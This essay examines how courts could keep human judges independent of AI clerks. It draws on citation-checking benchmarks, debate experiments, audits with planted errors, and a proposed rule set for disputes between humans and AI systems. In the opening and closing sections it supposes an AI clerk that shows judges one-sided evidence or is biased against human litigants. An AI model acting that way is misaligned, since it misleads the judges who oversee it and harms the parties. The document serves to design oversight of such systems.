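The evidence an AI clerk provides helps a judge only if checking it is easier than doing the whole task. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced over-reliance on AI only when they were easier to check than the task was to do. A judge can easily check a page the clerk quotes, but cannot easily tell whether the clerk missed another relevant page.

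Under this arrangement, the AI clerk chooses which passages the judge reads. If it returns eight passages that favour the landlord and misses the two that favour the tenant, the judge will reach an independent conclusion, but from one-sided evidence. It would help if the judge asked separately for the best evidence on each side, and also read a random part of the case file without the clerk.

### What citation-checking software can verify

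Software can check some of the AI clerk's evidence before the judge spends time on it. The benchmark that Liu and colleagues built contains 1,300 excerpts with 4,499 citations, of which 1,107 have an error. They tested several systems on 390 of the excerpts. GPT-5 found the most errors, while Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, raised fewer false alarms when running on the Opus 4.8 model:

| Error | Found by GPT-5 | Found by Claude Code |
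|---|---|---|
| The case does not exist | 100% | 93.5% |
| The name and reference belong to different cases | 100% | 83.8% |
| The quotation has altered words | 95.2% | 71.7% |
| The case does not support the point | 83.2% | 66.4% |
| The page number is wrong | 52.8% | 3.6% |

About 41% of GPT-5's warnings were correct, compared with 76% of Claude Code's. A court would have to choose between missing more errors and investigating more false alarms. False alarms would probably make up a larger share of the warnings in real rulings, because about a quarter of the benchmark's citations were faulty and an ordinary ruling should have far fewer.

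Some failures came from gaps in the databases. Many page numbers are available only through Westlaw or LexisNexis, and about a fifth of the opinions that the systems retrieved had no usable text or no page numbers. The test set included 132 genuine citations that could not be found in the free database CourtListener. GPT-5 wrongly flagged a quarter of them, and the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged two-thirds.

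Thorough checking also takes a lot of computing. GPT-5 averaged 15.3 steps per excerpt and hit its limit of 30 steps in 29.5% of them, although the median excerpt had only two citations. The longest brief the researchers collected had more than 1,000. Still, the software found over ten errors that human lawyers made before chatbots existed, including misspelled case names and wrong volume numbers.

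The software can therefore check fairly reliably that a case exists and that a quotation is accurate. It is less reliable at checking whether the case supports the point. The benchmark doesn't test whether the software can detect that a later court has overruled a case, and CourtListener doesn't record this. The benchmark also doesn't test for omissions, since every planted error is in a citation already in the text.

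### Commissioning opposed drafts

In a tenancy dispute, a judge could ask one AI system for the best ruling in favour of the tenant and another for the best ruling in favour of the landlord. Neither draft would then look like the default answer, and each system could strengthen its case by exposing what the other left out.

Two studies found that people judged more accurately after seeing both sides argued. In the other half of Rahman and colleagues' sessions, two AI advisers argued opposite sides, and participants' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1%. With a single adviser, it slipped from 61.4% to 60.0%. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments, with 507 people in all, on unfamiliar questions about science and technology. Reading a debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single adviser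 again did not improve it.

These comparisons overstate the benefit of opposed drafts, because the single adviser argued for an assigned answer and was wrong about half the time, whereas a good AI clerk might be right in 95% of cases. Someone who always followed that clerk would be far more accurate than the people who heard both sides in either experiment. With such an accurate clerk, adding a persuasive draft for the wrong side could do more harm than good, at least where one answer is clearly correct. According to Carro and colleagues' review, debate helped in earlier experiments when the debaters could see a text that the human could not, but it helped less consistently when everyone had the same information.

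Each of the two new experiments used one model to argue both sides, so neither shows whether using a different model for each side works better. Two models might catch more of each other's omissions, but different models often give similar answers to legal questions, so both could miss the same precedent.

Reading two drafts also takes longer. Participants in Rahman and colleagues' study spent about 11 minutes on a single factual claim, and a full appeal can contain dozens. In many cases the parties' lawyers have already written opposing arguments, which judges could read first. Opposed drafts would add most where one side is missing, as in warrant applications and default judgments, or where one side has no lawyer.

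### Human clerks, cases without AI, and time

Human clerks give a judge a second reader who doesn't depend on the AI clerk. They can search the file independently, argue with the judge and notice when a draft makes a hard case look easy. But they need salaries, make mistakes too, and may quietly use AI themselves, as the staff of two American federal judges did. Ho and Martin point out that even a ban might not stop a curious clerk from using AI on a personal device, and that ordinary Google searches now return AI-written summaries.

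Keeping a random share of cases free of AI would help judges and clerks stay in practice. Some evidence from Utah suggests that practice matters. De Figueiredo and colleagues report that judges who had been prosecutors spent about two minutes longer on each warrant application than other judges and were less likely to approve it. People who have written such applications may know what to look for, though the researchers could only guess at the reason. But parties whose cases go without AI may wait longer and lose the benefit of a wider search.

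Both of these arrangements depend on the judge spending enough time. One Utah judge approved a warrant application of nearly 2,700 words in 46 seconds. To read all of it, the judge would have had to read about 3,500 words a minute. Another spent 39 seconds on a warrant that named no person or place and allowed police to seize "[a] rose gold iPhone".

A limit on caseload would give judges time to read. A judge who works 1,600 hours a year has 48 minutes per case when deciding 2,000 cases and four hours when deciding 400. The limit requires more judges or a longer queue. It also doesn't ensure that judges use the time to read, and the Utah study doesn't show that the fastest judges were the busiest. Most of the other arrangements need a caseload limit because it makes independent judgment possible, but the limit isn't enough by itself.

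### Training, choice of tool, and logs

Training is cheap and popular with institutions. In Pakistan, it steered judges toward safer kinds of requests but probably increased the amount of substantive work they delegated. Williams argues that courts use training and checklists in place of evidence about how often a tool fails. He describes a law firm whose written policy required lawyers to verify AI output independently. One of its lawyers filed invented material anyway, and the court ordered the lawyer to take training courses. If nobody has measured how often a particular product misses precedents, a judge can't learn that from a course.

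A court that chooses its own tools can at least measure how much human checking their output needs. Scottish Legal News reports that courts in England have assessed this in pilots. Building a model gives a court the most control, but it is expensive. South Korea's Supreme Court has spent more than $7 million on a model for sentencing. Ho and Martin recommend a cheaper system in which a court runs the interface and judges can put the same question to models from several companies. Stanford's version serves nearly 40,000 people. It is run by one or two full-time engineers, one part-time employee and some contractors, and costs tens of thousands of dollars a month in model fees.

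They also suggest contract terms that forbid companies from keeping judges' questions or training on them, and that require notice when a model changes. The system should record which version produced each answer. Comparing products can reveal large differences. When asked to list all federal crimes, a Westlaw tool found fewer than half as many as Google's Gemini Deep Research and listed 121 provisions that don't exist. Ho's laboratory builds legal research software, so he isn't a neutral reviewer, but judges could repeat such tests themselves.

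A court's choice of AI tool protects its judges only if the judges make that choice themselves. If a ministry or the court's managers pick the product and write its standing instructions, court ownership may just move power from a company to an official.

New York's courts already keep the AI prompts of judges and staff as records subject to audit and disclosure, according to Williams. However, judges who fear exposure may stop asking useful but embarrassing questions.

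Under existing rules, the parties rarely learn much about how a judge used AI. Learning only that the judge used it wouldn't help them much. A more useful disclosure would list the precedents and documents that the AI clerk retrieved, without revealing its recommendation or the judge's private notes. Either side could then point out a missing precedent before the ruling became final. This would add another round of argument, and people without lawyers would benefit least.

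### How a court could measure hollowing

Suppose two judges each receive 1,000 drafts, 20 of which are wrong. One reads carefully and rejects exactly those 20. The other rejects 20 at random to look independent, and will usually catch none of the wrong ones. Both have an adoption rate of 98%, so a court can't tell from that rate alone whether it has a good clerk or a passive judge. Williams makes the same point about legal AI in general, writing that a high acceptance rate "may reflect a reliable tool or a lenient reviewer".

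A court can learn more by splitting the adoption rate by difficulty. A careful judge might adopt 99% of drafts in easy cases and 85% in hard ones, while a passive judge might adopt 98% in both. People who haven't seen the drafts should sort the cases, since the AI clerk may not recognise which cases are hard for it. Even then, a high rate in both groups could reflect an excellent clerk rather than a passive judge.

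A written provisional view makes the figures much more useful. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) sets out four outcomes that researchers can count when they know the right answer:

| | The person keeps the first view | The person switches to the AI's view |
|---|---|---|
| First view right, AI wrong | Correct self-reliance | Over-reliance |
| First view wrong, AI right | Incorrect self-reliance | Correct reliance on AI |

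When a judge's first view matches the AI clerk's advice, nobody can tell whether the judge relied on the clerk. If the two agree at the outset in 90 of 100 cases, only the other ten can provide evidence of whether the judge relies on it.

Courts can easily record how long a judge spends on each draft, but the figures are open to dispute. After the Utah study reported a median review of about three minutes, the state's judiciary replied that the average was about 12 minutes in its own data and that the researchers had used inaccurate data, according to KSL NewsRadio's *Researchers question time spent approving search warrants. Utah Judiciary disagrees with conclusions* (2026). Both figures could be correct. If nine reviews take three minutes each and one takes 93, the median is three and the average is 12. Courts should therefore publish the whole distribution, alongside the length of the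 documents. Recorded times can still be misleading, because a judge can leave a draft open without reading it.

An auditor could test a judge's review of drafts directly by planting errors in them. The auditor would take sound drafts from closed cases, remove a controlling precedent from some, alter a fact in others, and mix them with ordinary training exercises. Using closed cases keeps the planted errors out of real rulings. The auditor should also include untouched drafts, because otherwise a judge who rejected every draft would get a perfect score.

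The test needs many drafts to be informative. If a judge catches 12 of 20 planted errors, the estimated catch rate is 60%, but the true rate could plausibly be from about 36% to 81%. Catching 60 of 100 narrows the range to roughly 50% to 70%. Judges will probably also be more careful when they suspect a test.

The best test of AI's influence is to take a random sample of cases and have one judge decide each case with AI and another decide it without, since the same judge can't come fresh to a case twice. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) found that different judges follow different decision rules and reach different outcomes in similar cases, so the court also needs to measure how often two unaided judges disagree. If they disagree in 20% of cases, and an aided judge disagrees with an unaided one in 28%, the extra eight points suggest that AI is changing results, though they don't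 show whether the changes are improvements.

Giving judges opposing drafts would measure the drafts' influence more precisely. In a closed case, half of a group of judges could receive a draft for the tenant and the other half a draft for the landlord. If 70% of the first half rule for the tenant and only 30% of the second half do, the choice of draft has changed the rate of rulings for the tenant by 40 percentage points. Over many cases, this would be close to a direct measure of hollowing. The test would take a lot of judges' time, so a court might run it once a year.

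### A minimum set for a human-only seat

A rule that only humans can be judges doesn't control how they work, and a rule that the human must do the judging is hard to check. Rules on staff, money, time and tools can't guarantee independent judgment, but they do affect how judges work, and anyone can check them by counting clerks and cases or reading a budget.

| Rule | What it secures | How it can still fail |
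|---|---|---|
| Who sits | A human holds the seat and signs | The human signs drafts unread |
| Staff | People who can search the file for the judge | They all use the same AI clerk |
| Budget | Nobody can remove those people by cutting funds | The money goes to software |
| Time | Enough hours to study each case | The judge doesn't use them |
| Tools | The judge can compare and replace AI clerks | The products share a blind spot |

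The following minimum set is a proposal, and its numbers are starting points for a court to test:

1. In disputes between humans and AI systems, each human judge records a provisional view before seeing any AI recommendation, and the court may not rule until all the human judges have done so.
2. Each human judge chooses and can dismiss at least two human clerks, paid from a budget that the legislature can't cut during the judge's term.
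3. Each human judge takes part in no more than about 100 full decisions a year, which leaves around 16 hours for each.
4. The human judges jointly choose their AI tools from at least two suppliers and control the standing instructions.
5. The human judges and their clerks handle a random 5% of cases without AI.
6. Auditors within the judiciary, some of them human, inspect sealed logs and publish yearly results from planted errors and opposed drafts.

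The first three arrangements matter most. A provisional view is worth little unless the judge has time to form it, and a judge without human clerks would have to work through a large file alone or ask the AI. Collecting the human judges' views separately also keeps them from all following the same draft or colleague. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, the best human results came from combining several people's answers in a weighted vote, which raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

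This set of arrangements would be expensive, and a hostile majority could still get around it by changing the constitution, moving disputes to another court or writing laws that no human can follow. The yearly tests would also be slow to detect a problem in the cases that matter most. If the court hears only 30 disputes between humans and AI systems a year, it would need to add closed or invented cases to the tests to learn much about any one judge.

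### When human judging makes things worse

Human judges working without AI are slower and often less accurate, which harms the people waiting for a ruling. In the Los Angeles debt study, law students working alone were less accurate than the software on every legal requirement. A judge's independence doesn't help a person who loses a home because the judge, working unaided, missed a defect in the creditor's papers.

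The proposal partly answers this objection because it doesn't ban AI. In 95% of cases the judge can still use AI to search and to test a provisional view. But the judge will sometimes stick to a mistaken first view that the AI clerk would have corrected, so some people will be worse off.

Whether humans benefit overall from a judge's independence depends on which side the mistakes favor. Suppose a judge who works independently gets ten of 100 disputes between humans and AI systems wrong, five in each direction. A judge who follows the AI clerk gets only six wrong, but all six go against humans, so humans wrongly lose one more case than they would with the independent judge. If those six errors were evenly split, requiring independence would hurt the people it was meant to protect, because they would wrongly lose five cases instead of three.

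A court can't know in advance whether its AI clerks are biased against humans, so it has good reason to keep testing them. If years of tests showed no such bias, the court could relax the rules for routine disputes. It should be slower to relax them for constitutional cases, because a new model could have a new bias and a bad precedent would affect many later cases.

Human litigants could also have the right to waive the slower procedure. Someone who needs a benefit payment this week may reasonably prefer a fast AI-drafted ruling to a careful human one in six months. But if the human procedure were always slow, nearly everyone would waive it, and the human judges would have few cases to decide. The right to waive would therefore work only if the court had enough human judges and clerks to keep the wait short.
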